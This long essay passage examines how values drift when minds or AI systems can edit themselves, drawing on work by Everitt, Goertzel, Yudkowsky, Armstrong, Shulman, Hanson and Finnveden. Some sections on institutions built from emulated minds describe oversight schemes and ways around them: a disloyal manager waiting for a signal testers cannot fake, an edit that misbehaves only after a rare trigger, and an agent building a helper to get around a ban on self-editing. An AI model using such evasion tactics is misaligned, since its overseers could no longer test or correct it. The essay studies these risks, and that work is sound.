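The proof for the realistic agent starts by supposing that the agent is about to choose a successor that would do worse, by the original values, in some situation that might arise. The agent could instead take the same outward action and leave itself unchanged, which would give a higher expected score. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score would therefore never choose the worse successor. The same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice and to every choice after that. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one of the best strategies leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent following any of the best strategies would never choose a worse successor.

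Everitt and colleagues call it nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original values, since their method of scoring plans has that aim built in. Their proof also requires the agent to know exactly what each edit would do and to choose perfectly. They assume that neither the agent's utility nor the world's response depends on the edits, which rules out most of Bostrom's exceptions. For example, the world's response depends on Tom's edits if a lender can read his values, and his utility depends on them if he wants to become compassionate.

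The theorem poses a problem for anyone who hopes to keep learning what is worth caring about. If an agent's designers intended its utility function to change as it learned, a realistic agent would want to edit itself to stop learning. A twelve-year-old who reasoned the same way and could edit their own mind might also stop their values from developing. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent fooling itself. Ruth, for example, could keep her concern for animals but arrange to see only happy ones.

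In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak dropped the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. Their agent starts with a plan that falls short of the best one by at most a small amount, ε. Because the agent discounts the future by a factor of γ per step, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ today, so δ could be as large as ε/γ^(t−1) and still fit within that margin. This limit grows exponentially with t until the agent could lose everything it originally valued.

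Suppose Tom values each year 1% less than the one before, and his plan is within 1% of the best. After about 460 years, his edits could, in the worst case, leave him achieving nothing he cared about at sixty. If he discounted the future less, the danger would grow more slowly.

Tětek and colleagues found that being mistaken did less harm than choosing imperfectly. An agent that is slightly wrong about the world, or about what it ought to value, but chooses perfectly given what it believes, loses only a limited amount, and the limit doesn't grow with time. These results describe the worst case rather than the typical one. But nobody's plan for their life is within 1% of the best available, so people are imperfect choosers, for whom the limit doesn't hold.

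### Whether people resemble these agents

Armstrong's prediction is about people, who don't have a single, clearly written utility function and whose desires often conflict. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He expects self-editing agents to remove such inconsistencies.

But removing an inconsistency means deciding which desire should give way. If Tom edits himself on Monday morning, when he is ambitious, he might delete his love of leisure, but on Saturday he might delete his ambition instead. Either edit could make his values more stable, but he would become a very different man depending on which day he made it. Self-editing might therefore fix a person's values without preserving most of what they cared about before.

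People also know little about their own values. Bostrom suggests that when we seem happy to let our values drift, it is often because we want our beliefs about what we care about to improve as we learn more about ourselves. Someone who wrote down their values at sixty and locked the list might protect a mistake.

A mind that waited until it was sure before fixing its values could still fix the wrong ones. According to Armstrong's post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, someone who revises their morality until it is consistent will stop when they no longer feel any urge to change it. They can judge whether they have revised it enough only by that same morality, so an error in the original set-up can make them stop in the wrong place. One reader of the post asked at what age people should fix themselves in place "like a sea squirt". A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable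 rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Some people have values about their own values. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child. They may not like children, but they predict that they will come to love this one for its own sake. They may already want to be someone who cares about another person in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in values that comes with it. Either explanation makes the decision consistent with goal preservation. But if we can explain every change by adding another value the person must already have had, the argument no longer predicts anything. To make predictions, we would have to say in advance which changes people will accept.

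People may also be partly hedonistic in Everitt's sense. If Ruth can't stop thinking about slaughterhouses, she might be tempted by an edit that would let her stop minding. Her concern for animals would count against it, but she also wants to be happy. If she wanted relief badly enough, she could accept the edit even while being realistic about the consequences.

### What it costs to welcome change

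Many people say they want their values to evolve. A reader of Armstrong's post wrote that he didn't want anyone to change his values by secret hypnosis, but did want them to develop naturally so that he wouldn't get stuck in some repetitive behaviour. Another reader replied that this preference is just one more value, which the first reader would have to weigh against his others. If he lets his values change, his later self will do less for the things he cares about now. By his present standards that is a loss, and he should accept it only if he values the change more.

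According to the reply, the loss from value drift also grows with a person's power. Suppose Ruth can spare 20 animals a year from suffering, and that letting her values drift would reduce this by a tenth. Over 50 years she would spare 100 fewer animals, which she might accept for the sake of a more varied life. If she had 100 copies who each lived for 500 years, the same drift would mean 100,000 fewer, and she would need a much stronger reason to welcome it. But if she also valued variety in each copy's life, the benefits would grow along with the loss, and her greater power alone wouldn't settle whether she should let her values drift.

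Ruth could often satisfy a taste for variety without changing her terminal values. She could learn languages, move to another continent and take up a new profession every thirty years, and still care about animals as much as ever. She needs to let her terminal values change only if she wants that change for its own sake. Some people seem to want it, and the goal-preservation argument doesn't show that they are irrational, but they will have a disadvantage that people who fix their values avoid.

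### Goertzel's middle course

Armstrong himself would let his values change, as long as they didn't change too much. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel tries to work out how a self-editing mind could do this. He proposes giving an AI system "metagoals", or goals about how its other goals may change. He doubts that designers could make some goals uneditable, because the rest of the system would find ways around them. Omohundro similarly argues that an agent made to feel sick at the thought of editing itself might build another agent to do that thinking.

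Goertzel's first metagoal aims at stability. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. In each period of length N, the system tries to ensure that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)),

where c is less than 1. In other words, each change has to be smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion. If Tom's first change is 1 unit and c is 0.8, all his changes together can never exceed 5 units, however long he lives. With c at 0.99 they could add up to 100 units, so the choice of c matters a great deal. Goertzel doesn't expect the changes to shrink all the way to zero, because random events will keep disturbing the system. He expects them to settle at a low level, like a slight tremor.

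Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the whole system would settle down. The theorem says that if a process brings every pair of starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion each time it runs, it has exactly one resting point and approaches it from any start. Tom needs only his own changes to shrink, which doesn't require him to become more like anyone else. He may not want the stronger condition, because if every pair of minds grew more alike, a cruel mind and a kind one that followed the same process would end up with the same pattern of values. Like the pull towards a common centre in the previous section, this would make minds stable without preserving the values each started with.

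Goertzel's other kind of metagoal, "moderated goal evolution", lets goals keep changing at a limited speed. One version requires that d(G(t+N), G(t)) never exceed some limit k. This rules out sudden conversions but allows steady movement in one direction. If the limit were 0.01 units a year, Tom could move 5 units in 500 years. A person who wanted to stay near their original values would also need a limit on the total distance from them.

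Goertzel relies on Schauder's theorem for this version, which guarantees that a resting point exists under three conditions. The range of possible states must be *compact*, which roughly means that a finite set of examples comes close to every state the system could reach. Limited hardware might ensure this. The range must also be *convex*, so that blending any two workable patterns of behaviour gives another workable one. Finally, the process must be *continuous*, so that small changes in goals produce only small changes in the system's likely behaviour. A mind might fail this last condition if one new belief could reorganise everything it cared about.

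Schauder's theorem doesn't provide a way to find the resting point. Goertzel suggests that a system with enough computing power could search for it by simulating many edited versions of itself and rejecting those that changed too much. Tom might do this with copies, if he had the resources to run them. He would also have to remain simple enough to predict his own behaviour, so Goertzel expects the search to encourage self-understanding.

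Goertzel describes his proofs as sketches, and he lists several ways the first metagoal could fail. The system might spend too little effort on it. Outside events might change the system's goals faster than it could stabilize them, or one rare disaster might undo centuries of caution. The measure d might omit something important, so that Tom's values changed while d showed them as stable. In Goertzel's more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure can also change gradually, which would let Tom correct a poor measure but would also allow both to drift.

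Finally, he suggests combining the metagoals. A system would normally let its goals evolve slowly, but keep them fixed when it couldn't tell whether a change was safe. If it persistently failed to achieve its goals, or could no longer survive or grow under these rules, it could relax them and change more freely. If Tom followed this plan, he would keep his love of leisure through good centuries, but might give it up in a long period of subsistence wages.

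## The case that self-editing would change values without anyone intending it

A mind that wants to keep its values can still lose them. Goal preservation gives Tom a reason to be careful, but he can only protect his values from edits whose effects he understands. He might strengthen his memory and become less forgiving because he now remembers every insult. Better engineering could prevent such accidents. But even if Tom fully understood and approved each edit, after a few hundred of them he might want things that would have horrified him at sixty.

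### Parts that evolved together

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects self-editing to cause accidents because of how the brain evolved. Over thousands of generations, natural selection tested each part alongside the existing ones, so a part works properly only if its neighbours behave roughly as they always have. Selection made brains robust against common problems, such as the loss of a single neuron, but there was no selection pressure to prepare them for anything that never happened. When someone edits one part, all the others have to work in conditions they didn't evolve for.

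One of Yudkowsky's examples is psychosis, which can follow from a chemical imbalance so slight that researchers still struggle to identify it. Another is Williams syndrome, which more directly affects what people care about. People with the syndrome lack a stretch of chromosome 7. They are extremely sociable, and as children they don't show the usual fear of unfamiliar adults. Yudkowsky borrows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual but their frontal lobes are not, so signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, prevail more often. A rival explanation is that they talk well because conversation is one of the few skills they can practise, but that wouldn't account for the missing fear. If Deacon is right, Tom could change how he feels about strangers by resizing a part of his brain that handles shapes.

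Yudkowsky thinks the danger would grow with each edit. The first five might work because the brain can tolerate some disturbance, and the sixth might fail because that tolerance had been used up. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear. A person's goals might also shift slightly with each edit as the balance of their emotions changed, and they would judge the result with the edited brain.

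He doesn't think safe editing is impossible. A far more capable AI system might change one part while adjusting the five parts that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. Someone working by trial and error would have to become clever enough to edit safely before their mistakes did too much damage.

Bostrom has suggested checking whether an enhancement is risky by asking if evolution could easily have made the same change. Some drugs improve memory by boosting acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. If more acetylcholine did only good, we would expect the brain to make more already. The extra acetylcholine may use up a limited memory or make people forget something else. But some drawbacks may no longer matter. A brain that used more energy was a serious burden when food was scarce, and a larger head made birth more dangerous. Tom doesn't eat and won't go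 through birth again, so some edits that evolution selected against could be safe for him.

### Whether brains are fragile

Diego Caleiro's *Human Minds are Fragile* makes the stronger claim that very small physical changes can transform a person's moral behaviour. He mentions LSD, magnetic interference with the amygdala and damage to the frontal lobes. Readers objected that this evidence is weaker than he suggests. Even if many serial killers have damaged amygdalas, most people with damaged amygdalas may never hurt anyone, and doctors still can't predict well how a particular injury will affect a patient. One reader found it more remarkable that brains are so resilient, given how easily random memory errors crash a computer.

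People sometimes relearn skills after severe brain injuries, and unused areas of the brain can take on new work. A brain that tolerates accidental imbalances should also tolerate some deliberate ones, especially if they come slowly enough for the rest of it to adapt. Caleiro replies that this robustness covers problems an animal is likely to face, such as ageing and internal bleeding. The programmers of an emulation could make changes that no animal has undergone, to parts of the mind that have no protection against them.

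Even a very robust brain might keep Tom functioning after a bad edit without preserving his values. He would go on talking, working and passing memory tests, so nobody would have a reason to look at his values. A fragile mind would fail at once, and the technicians would undo the edit. Robustness therefore makes Tom less likely to go mad, but it does little to rule out a small change in his values that lasts for centuries.

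Edits that change every part in the same proportion, such as speeding Tom up, should be among the safer ones because they preserve the relations between the parts. Speeding him up might still cause trouble if he had to deal with the ordinary world, since brains learn to connect events that happen close together. At 100 times human speed, the wait between pressing a doorbell and hearing it would feel a hundred times longer to him. A virtual world that ran at his speed would solve this.

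### Small risks over many edits

If each edit has a probability p of shifting Tom's values without his noticing, and the edits are independent, the chance of at least one shift in n edits is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each edit has a 0.1% chance of unintentionally changing Tom's values, the chance of at least one such change over 1,000 edits is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Editing himself once a month, Tom would make 1,000 edits in 83 years of subjective time, or ten calendar months if he runs at 100 times human speed. To keep the total risk below 5%, he would need to keep the risk per edit below about one in 20,000.

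Yudkowsky's argument implies that the risk would rise with each edit. If the first edit carried a risk of one in a million, the second two in a million, and so on up to one in a thousand for the thousandth, the chance that anything had gone wrong would be only 0.5% after 100 edits but 39% after 1,000. Tom would have an excellent safety record just as editing was becoming dangerous, and he might well take that record as a reason to edit more often.

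These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the size of each shift. At a 0.1% chance per edit, 1,000 edits would cause one shift on average. In the random-walk model described earlier, 83 years of ordinary experience would give copies of Tom a spread of about 0.9 units, and one accidental shift of 0.1 units would add little to that. Accidents would matter much more if they were large or tended to push in the same direction. They would also matter more if Tom had already stopped experience from changing him, since editing would then be the main remaining source of drift.

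### Imperfect choices and mistaken beliefs

Even if engineers removed every accident from the editing process, Tom could still choose his edits badly. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that choose imperfectly and could lose exponentially more over time as a result. They compared this flaw with three others: slightly wrong values, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and too little patience. The table applies their formulas to an agent that discounts the future by 1% a year. It shows upper limits on the losses, as a share of the most the agent could have achieved.

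| Failing | Example | Most it could cost | Does self-editing make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | Picks a plan within 1% of the best | 1% at first, everything after about 460 years | Yes |
| Wrong values | Misjudges how good each year is by up to 1% of the maximum | 2% | No |
| Wrong beliefs | Gets probabilities wrong by up to 0.1% each year | 18% | No |
| Impatience | Discounts by 1% a year when 0.1% would be right | 87% | No |

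Self-editing doesn't worsen the last three failings, because an agent that chooses perfectly will reject any edit it judges harmful. The failings may still cause large losses. If the error in the agent's beliefs were 1% instead of 0.1%, the limit on the loss would rise above 99%, because small errors about each year add up over the century or so that the agent effectively plans for. The impatient agent finds 69 good years followed by nothing as attractive as 69 years of nothing followed by good years from then on, so it could choose the first and lose 87%.

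Imperfect choices do the most damage in distant years, which the agent discounts. Tom has lost little that mattered to him if he really cares less about the distant future, but he has made a terrible mistake if he discounts it only because planning that far ahead is too hard.

Tětek and colleagues also describe an edit that makes an agent behave badly only after one unlikely event. The edit does almost no harm on average, so an agent that chooses nearly perfectly might accept it. If the event happens, though, the agent can lose everything. Tests would probably miss this damage, since the testers would have to think of the event first.

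Tom's situation is less bleak than the one these results assume. The agent can make any edit at any time, and nobody outside it can correct its goals or behaviour. It also doesn't explicitly know how imperfect its choices are. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew this would be more reluctant to edit itself. Tom does know that he makes mistakes, and he has friends who could warn him.

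Another assumption has the opposite effect. The model treats self-editing as separate from anything the agent does in the world, but people also change themselves by changing their surroundings, as Ruth did when she moved to a valley full of sheep farmers. A mind that could make only small direct edits might still change itself almost without limit, given enough time and some control over where and with whom it lived.

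### Gandhi and the pills

Ruth refused a pill that would have made her want to kill people. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* replaces that pill with a long series of weaker ones. Somebody offers the pacifist Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again.

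Gandhi might decide after careful thought that he could safely take five pills, for $5 million, and no more. But by the time he considers a sixth, he has only 95% of his original reluctance. He cares a little less about pacifism, so 90% now seems perfectly safe to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who has 95% of his own reluctance, then 0.95ⁿ of the original reluctance remains after n rounds. That is 90.25% after two rounds, less than half after 14, and less than a tenth after 45. The original Gandhi would have been horrified by the last one, even though every Gandhi along the way approved of his successor.

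Refusing the first pill would be safe, but it would mean turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that nobody could detect. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could instead vow to take exactly five pills. If he didn't trust his own vow, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the "Schelling point", an arbitrary place that becomes a boundary because people agree to treat it as one. The 95% Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90%, but the friend can hold him to the original limit because the friend hasn't been taking the pills.

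Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes people who edit their brains to be a little happier. Each edit makes the thought of permanent bliss less disturbing, and they envy the people who are never unhappy. Because they can always edit again, they take another step. Gandhi accepts a change in his values in exchange for a reward, but these people need no outside payment because the change itself is rewarding. That makes it harder to find a natural place to stop.

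### Whether a far-sighted mind would stop in time

Gandhi gets into trouble because he looks only one decision ahead. A mind that could predict its successors' choices would take them into account, as the realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues do, and might not need a friend to hold it to a vow.

Suppose there are exactly 100 pills. Each Gandhi would like to take up to five more, but would rather take none than six. The Gandhi who has taken 95 can take the rest, because only five are left. The Gandhi who has taken 94 knows that if he takes one more, his later selves will take the other five, making six in total, so he stops. The Gandhi who has taken 93 can then take one more, knowing that his next self will stop at 94. Working backwards gives a stopping place every six pills: 94, 88, 82, and so on down to 4. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and collects $4 million.

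So foresight can largely replace the vow, but the result depends on the number of pills and on Gandhi making no mistakes. With 102 pills instead of 100, one of the stopping places would be at zero, and he would refuse even the first. With an endless supply, he would have no last pill to reason back from. If he took a fifth pill by mistake, he would carry on to ten. If he slipped at every stopping place, he would end up where the short-sighted Gandhi did.

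All this requires Gandhi to know exactly how each pill will affect his willingness to take the next. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* gives reasons to doubt that a self-improving AI system could know this about itself. Its example is an agent that lowers its reluctance to hurt people so that it can make decisions faster. The agent would have to predict the choices of a more intelligent version of itself, and the effect might appear only ten edits later, when the agent was thinking quite differently. A rule against editing the same setting twice in a row wouldn't help, because the agent could edit others in between.

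A reader of the essay replied that almost any AI system would want to avoid drift, so its designers wouldn't have to solve the problem in advance. The essay's author answered that a system of roughly human intelligence might wrongly judge a small adjustment to be safe. That seems to describe Tom as well, since when he makes his first edit he will be about as intelligent as he was at sixty.

### Seven versions of Armstrong

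A chain of approved steps can also begin with a wish to be a better person. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagined what he might become if he could keep turning himself into the person he wanted to be. He was criticising Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

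The first Armstrong wants to care more about other people. The second makes himself care about all humans perfectly and increases his concern for animals. The third sees no reason why humans should count for more than animals, so he decides to care equally about every sentient creature. The fourth finds sentience too vague a boundary and includes all living things. The fifth thinks viruses make the boundary of life vague too, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. The sixth thinks everything is beautiful to the right observer and makes himself value everything. The seventh sees that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides he should try to destroy all life and keep whatever remains in a world where nothing changes.

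Armstrong says only that something like this could happen. He denies that the seventh version's values deserve any trust merely because they grew out of his own. He points out that torture could probably make him accept any values, and nobody would think that this made them his. He would want to change the path now that he has seen where it might lead.

His readers disagreed about which step was wrong. One rejected the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague an aim to preserve what Armstrong cares about. Another would have stopped the fourth Armstrong, since a blurred boundary doesn't make everything on either side equal, and we can care about creatures in proportion to their sentience. A third pointed out that the fifth Armstrong's decision is circular, because he resolves to value whatever is valuable. A fourth objected only to the last step.

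If readers can find these mistakes, a smarter Armstrong should find them too, and several readers expected him to become more intelligent as well as more altruistic. But the readers hadn't agreed on which step to forbid. Yudkowsky imagined showing the story to a young AI system as an example of what not to do. In his scenario, the system asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibited it. Another reader imagined a human replying that he wasn't smart enough to say and asking the system to make him a little smarter. The system then asks him for a rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

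Trusting the first Armstrong too much is also dangerous. One reader compared him to an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people on the grounds that women would be next. The man correctly predicts that one change would lead to the other, but he is wrong to oppose them. If he could veto every future version of himself, he would stay a racist for as long as he lived.

The narrow definition of drift depends on whether the earlier person would endorse the change on reflection, so the man's first reaction doesn't settle it. He might endorse the change if he heard the arguments and had time to weigh them. It is much harder to imagine the first Armstrong endorsing the destruction of all life. A reader suggested testing this with a simulated debate in which the last version of a person tries to convince the first. Another asked whether the last version would be allowed to use hypnosis.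 Banning unfair methods may not be enough, since the two versions could disagree about which methods are unfair, and a very clever debater might win fairly with a bad argument.

### When the tools follow the values

Roger Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher, sees a similar danger for whole societies. He assumes that people have built superintelligent AI systems that pursue whatever humans want. These systems also make it much easier to change what humans want, through drugs, gene editing, brain implants and highly persuasive media. People then decide to improve themselves, perhaps by removing the genes that contribute to psychopathy. The AI systems help them, are then guided by the improved people's values, and help with the next improvement. Dearnaley compares this to fixing a weathervane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to drive wherever the vane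 points.

A loop like this could settle down, swing back and forth, or run off in one direction, as it would if people competed to be holier than their neighbours. It could also change unpredictably within limits, like the weather in a stable climate, or wander without any limit. Dearnaley suspects that it would wander. He guesses that there is a roughly 50% chance that humanity ends up with values that barely overlap with ours, after steps that most people endorsed at the time, but he offers no model to support the figure.

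His explanation of why nothing would pull values back is more useful than the number. Human genes now limit how far a culture can drift, because every generation is born with much the same appetites and moral instincts. Genes supply the common centre in the models of drift discussed earlier. Once people can edit their genes, the centre moves too, and the process may become a random walk. Dearnaley imagines a society that decides, for no good reason, that everyone should love blue cheese. Today the fashion would pass, but people with gene editing could make the taste hereditary, and it would last until somebody edited the genes again.

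A random walk is also less likely to return to its starting point by chance when it has more directions to move in. The mathematician George Pólya proved that a random walk on a one- or two-dimensional grid will eventually return. The probability of returning is about 34% in three dimensions and about 7% in eight, and human values can vary in far more than eight ways.

Dearnaley's critics doubt that people would agree to edit their terminal values. Dearnaley cites the drug Ozempic, which many people take to reduce their hunger, as evidence that we will pay to change what we want. One critic answered that these people give up some pleasure in eating because they care more about being healthy or slim, so they have changed only a means to that end. Dearnaley's better example may be religious believers who want to become more devout for its own sake.

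The same critic thought that a superintelligent system would notice the problem and prevent it. Dearnaley replies that if the system serves the people alive at the time, it has no reason to side with their ancestors. Tom would face the same choice when he set up his editing software. Software that gives him whatever he currently wants will help with every step, while software that serves what he wanted at sixty will start refusing requests from later Toms, who may feel controlled by someone who no longer exists.

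### Testing edits on copies

Unlike Gandhi, an upload can try a pill on copies of himself first. Tom could make a set of copies, edit half of them, let them all live for a while and compare the two groups. Because the copies start out identical, any difference between the groups' averages too large to be chance must come from the edit.

Tom needs more copies the longer he watches them, because experience makes their values diverge even without an edit, and this can hide the edit's effect. In the random-walk model, with σ at 0.1 per √year, the copies have a spread of 0.1 after one year. About eight edited and eight unedited copies are then enough for a shift of 0.1 to be twice the standard error. After 100 years the spread is 1.0, and he would need about 800 of each. Tom could therefore check for immediate damage with few copies, but checking a single edit for slow damage would take about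 160,000 years of lived experience, from 1,600 copies living 100 years each. The copies would also be people, with their own views about being experimented on.

Testing edits on copies addresses only accidental changes. If Tom compares each edited copy only with his present self, small shifts can still add up, as they could under Goertzel's limit on the speed of change. He therefore also has to compare each copy with his original self.

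In a discussion below *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong suggests a way to measure the distance between two sets of values, U and V:

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U).

Both terms measure how well things go according to U. In the first, someone who holds U is in charge, and in the second, someone who holds V is. The distance is how much worse things would go, by the same measure, if the person in charge held V instead of U.

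By this measure, small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose that Ruth will leave her fortune to the one cause she scores highest. At thirty she gives an animal sanctuary 10, a children's hospital 9 and an opera house 0. By eighty her scores have changed, and she gives the hospital 10 and the opera house 9. At 130 she gives the opera house 10 and everything else less. The first change loses 1 point by her values at thirty, and the second loses 1 point by her values at eighty. But the two changes together lose 10 points by her values at thirty, because the money goes to the opera house. No limit on the loss from each change, as judged by the person making it, can guarantee a limit on the total loss as judged by that person's original values.

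Armstrong proposes penalising values for being far from the starting point, however reasonable the last step looked. He would also try to stop anyone from manipulating the process, but warns that this alone would only replace deliberate steering with a random walk. A reader of *Mahatma Armstrong* suggested limiting the number of steps instead. A person could move two or three steps from their original values, then raise the limit later if the new version of them approved. Unless the original also had to approve, this would bring back Gandhi's problem, because a changed person would be deciding how much further to change.

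Sotala objected to treating distance as bad in itself. He values literature, democracy and nature, but he wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced all of them with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. Armstrong's measure can allow for this, since a change that Sotala doesn't mind counts as no loss to him. But the original person still has to score whatever the later one chooses, and people often don't know what they think of something until they have lived with it. Ruth at thirty has no opinion of causes that nobody will think of for another 400 years. Someone would have to guess her scores, and the guesses would get worse the longer she lived.

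## Saved copies, resets and votes as ways to keep values steady

An upload could return to an earlier state of itself, which no brain can do. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. At that rate, Tom would have about 105,000 copies a year. If he suspected at 110 that he no longer cared about leisure as he once had, he could wake the Tom of sixty and ask him. To find out when he changed, he could wake a Tom from the middle of those fifty years, then one from the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. About 23 interviews would narrow a sudden change down to five minutes. Ruth's concern for animals faded slowly, so if she were an upload, she couldn't trace the loss to a single moment, but a dozen interviews would show how quickly it happened.

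Interviews like these can detect drift only after it has happened. Saved copies might also prevent it, or at least stop drifted minds from taking control.

### Workers with no time to change

In his 2010 paper on emulations, Shulman describes how an organisation could staff itself with minds whose values never change. It tests one emulation exhaustively, using staged situations and direct observation of his software, until it knows his loyalties. It then saves him in that state, so that every copy starts work with the same loyalties. After a short time, the organisation deletes each copy and starts another from the saved state, so that none lives long enough to want something else. Shulman expects the copies to have consented to this beforehand.

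In the random-walk model with σ at 0.1 per √year, a single Tom who worked for 500 years would typically end up 2.2 units from where he began. About 26,000 Toms could do the same hours by working a week each, and each would typically have moved 0.014 units by the time he was deleted.

Shulman thinks a government could fill its army, civil service and police with such copies, and even assign one to watch each resident. It might use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Countries that distrusted each other could also form joint inspection teams and regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so that they couldn't pass on military secrets.

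But the scheme keeps values steady by ensuring that no working Tom reaches sixty-one. An organisation full of Toms could spend centuries serving the values Tom held at sixty without producing a 500-year-old man who still held them.

### What the copies would fail to learn

Hanson's main objection in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) is that using brief copies would sacrifice much innovation. If one Tom learns to design bridges and another learns to negotiate contracts, there may be no easy way to merge them into a single Tom who can do both. The organisation could keep whichever Tom was best on average, but he might be much worse at each job than the specialist. Hanson accepts that brief copies have advantages, and in *The Age of Em* he estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, while losing whatever they might have learned from the work.

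The copies could leave notes for their successors, but notes take time to read. If each Tom works for an hour and leaves notes that take a minute to read, the sixty-first Tom will spend his whole hour reading. Someone could summarise the notes, but that person would have a lot of influence over what every later Tom believed.

Shulman's partial answer is to save a new state once a copy has learned what a job requires, and to make the next workers from that state. Training one Tom for ten years takes little time per worker if a million copies then use the training, but the new Tom has also had ten more years to drift. If the organisation trained its latest Tom for another ten years each time, then after fifty rounds the saved Tom would have 500 more years of experience, and he could have drifted as far as anyone who had lived that long without being reset. The organisation could avoid this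 by always going back to the original Tom, but then no worker could use a skill that took longer to learn than the organisation was willing to let him live.

Hanson also suspects that making people more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genes and culture have been fitting people into loyal teams for a very long time. Like Bostrom's test for enhancements, this argument applies only if evolution could have made the change. Evolution had little chance to select for loyalty to one's own copies, because nobody had any (identical twins come closest). Hanson's point about expense seems stronger. An organisation would have to keep finding and removing differences in values between its members, which would be especially hard if technicians can't inspect values separately from the rest of a mind.

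### What error correction can protect

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine whether an institution run by AI systems could faithfully pursue the same values for millions of years. They mostly have newly designed systems in mind, partly because they think human minds drift more than necessary. Most of their methods would also work on emulations.

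Storing information for that long is the easier part. Suppose each stored digit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping in a given year. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the value that at least two of them share, the result will be wrong only about three times in a million. It can protect calculations similarly by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. These methods assume that the numbers are discrete and that errors occur independently. A meteor would destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

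All this guarantees only that the computers store and run a mind correctly. Ruth's concern for animals faded without anything in her brain going wrong. If she had been an upload, error correction would have accurately stored each stage of that change.

Finnveden and colleagues see no way to avoid this risk altogether, because a mind that acts in the world has to keep learning about it. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it thinks, learning may shift them. Goals also depend on concepts. If Ruth learned enough about nervous systems to change what she understood by "suffering", she might start caring about a different set of creatures without deciding to.

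### Fresh judges and inexperienced supervisors

One proposed remedy is to give less power to minds that have learned a great deal and more to minds that have barely changed. When a new or very important question comes up, an institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks it to decide. For long jobs that require experience, less experienced copies supervise the worker. For example, a researcher might think about a problem for years but need approval for each new idea from copies who had spent far less time on it.

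Suppose Tom sets up a trust to protect a forest and appoints a copy of himself to manage it for 500 years. The manager will need to understand laws and markets that don't exist yet, so the trust can't keep resetting him. Instead, a fresh copy of Tom from the archive reads the accounts every month and can veto any sale. The fresh copy won't follow most of the manager's reasoning, but he will notice if the manager is selling the forest.

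The supervisor could check either whether the manager still has the right values or only whether he still intends to do whatever the fresh judges decide. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer the second check when the values are complicated, because it is easier to verify and because a manager who wants to follow the judges will ask them about an unfamiliar case instead of guessing. But if the judges went wrong, everybody else would too, so the institution would need several judges.

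An institution could also test the manager by putting copies of him into simulated crises. With unlimited copies, it could hold thousands of separate conversations with him, some under great stress and some after years in a different environment. The testers would be about as clever as he is, so they could usually spot any flaw that would give the simulation away. A disloyal manager might still wait for a signal that the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising him closely whenever something so unusual turned up, and using tools that read his thoughts directly.

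The testers might come across the idea that corrupted the manager, and it might corrupt them too. The institution would then depend on at least a few of them noticing and raising the alarm, after which it could reset the manager and all the testers.

### Majority votes

Voting applies the method for protecting stored digits to whole minds. If each copy has a probability p of having drifted, and the copies drift independently, the chance that at least two out of three have drifted is

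3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p at 5%, that is 0.7%. With five copies, the chance that at least three have drifted is 0.1%.

Voting helps less when the copies drift for the same reason. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of drifting. All the copies read the same book, which has a 1% chance of changing all of them, and the rest of the risk comes from their separate experiences. A majority will then have drifted at least 1% of the time, however many copies vote. If the book accounts for the whole 5%, voting doesn't help at all. The table shows how often a majority would have drifted in each case.

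| Copies voting | All drift independent | 1% chance of shared drift | All drift shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 1.0% | 5% |

Copies of one person are poorly suited to an independent vote because they share the same weaknesses. A flattering argument that wins over one copy will probably win over most of them. If the copies are deterministic programs that start from exactly the same state and receive the same information, they will all give the same answer, and a hundred votes will be worth no more than one. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose voters with slightly different backgrounds. But copies acquire different backgrounds by living apart for a while, which gives each copy's values more chance to drift.

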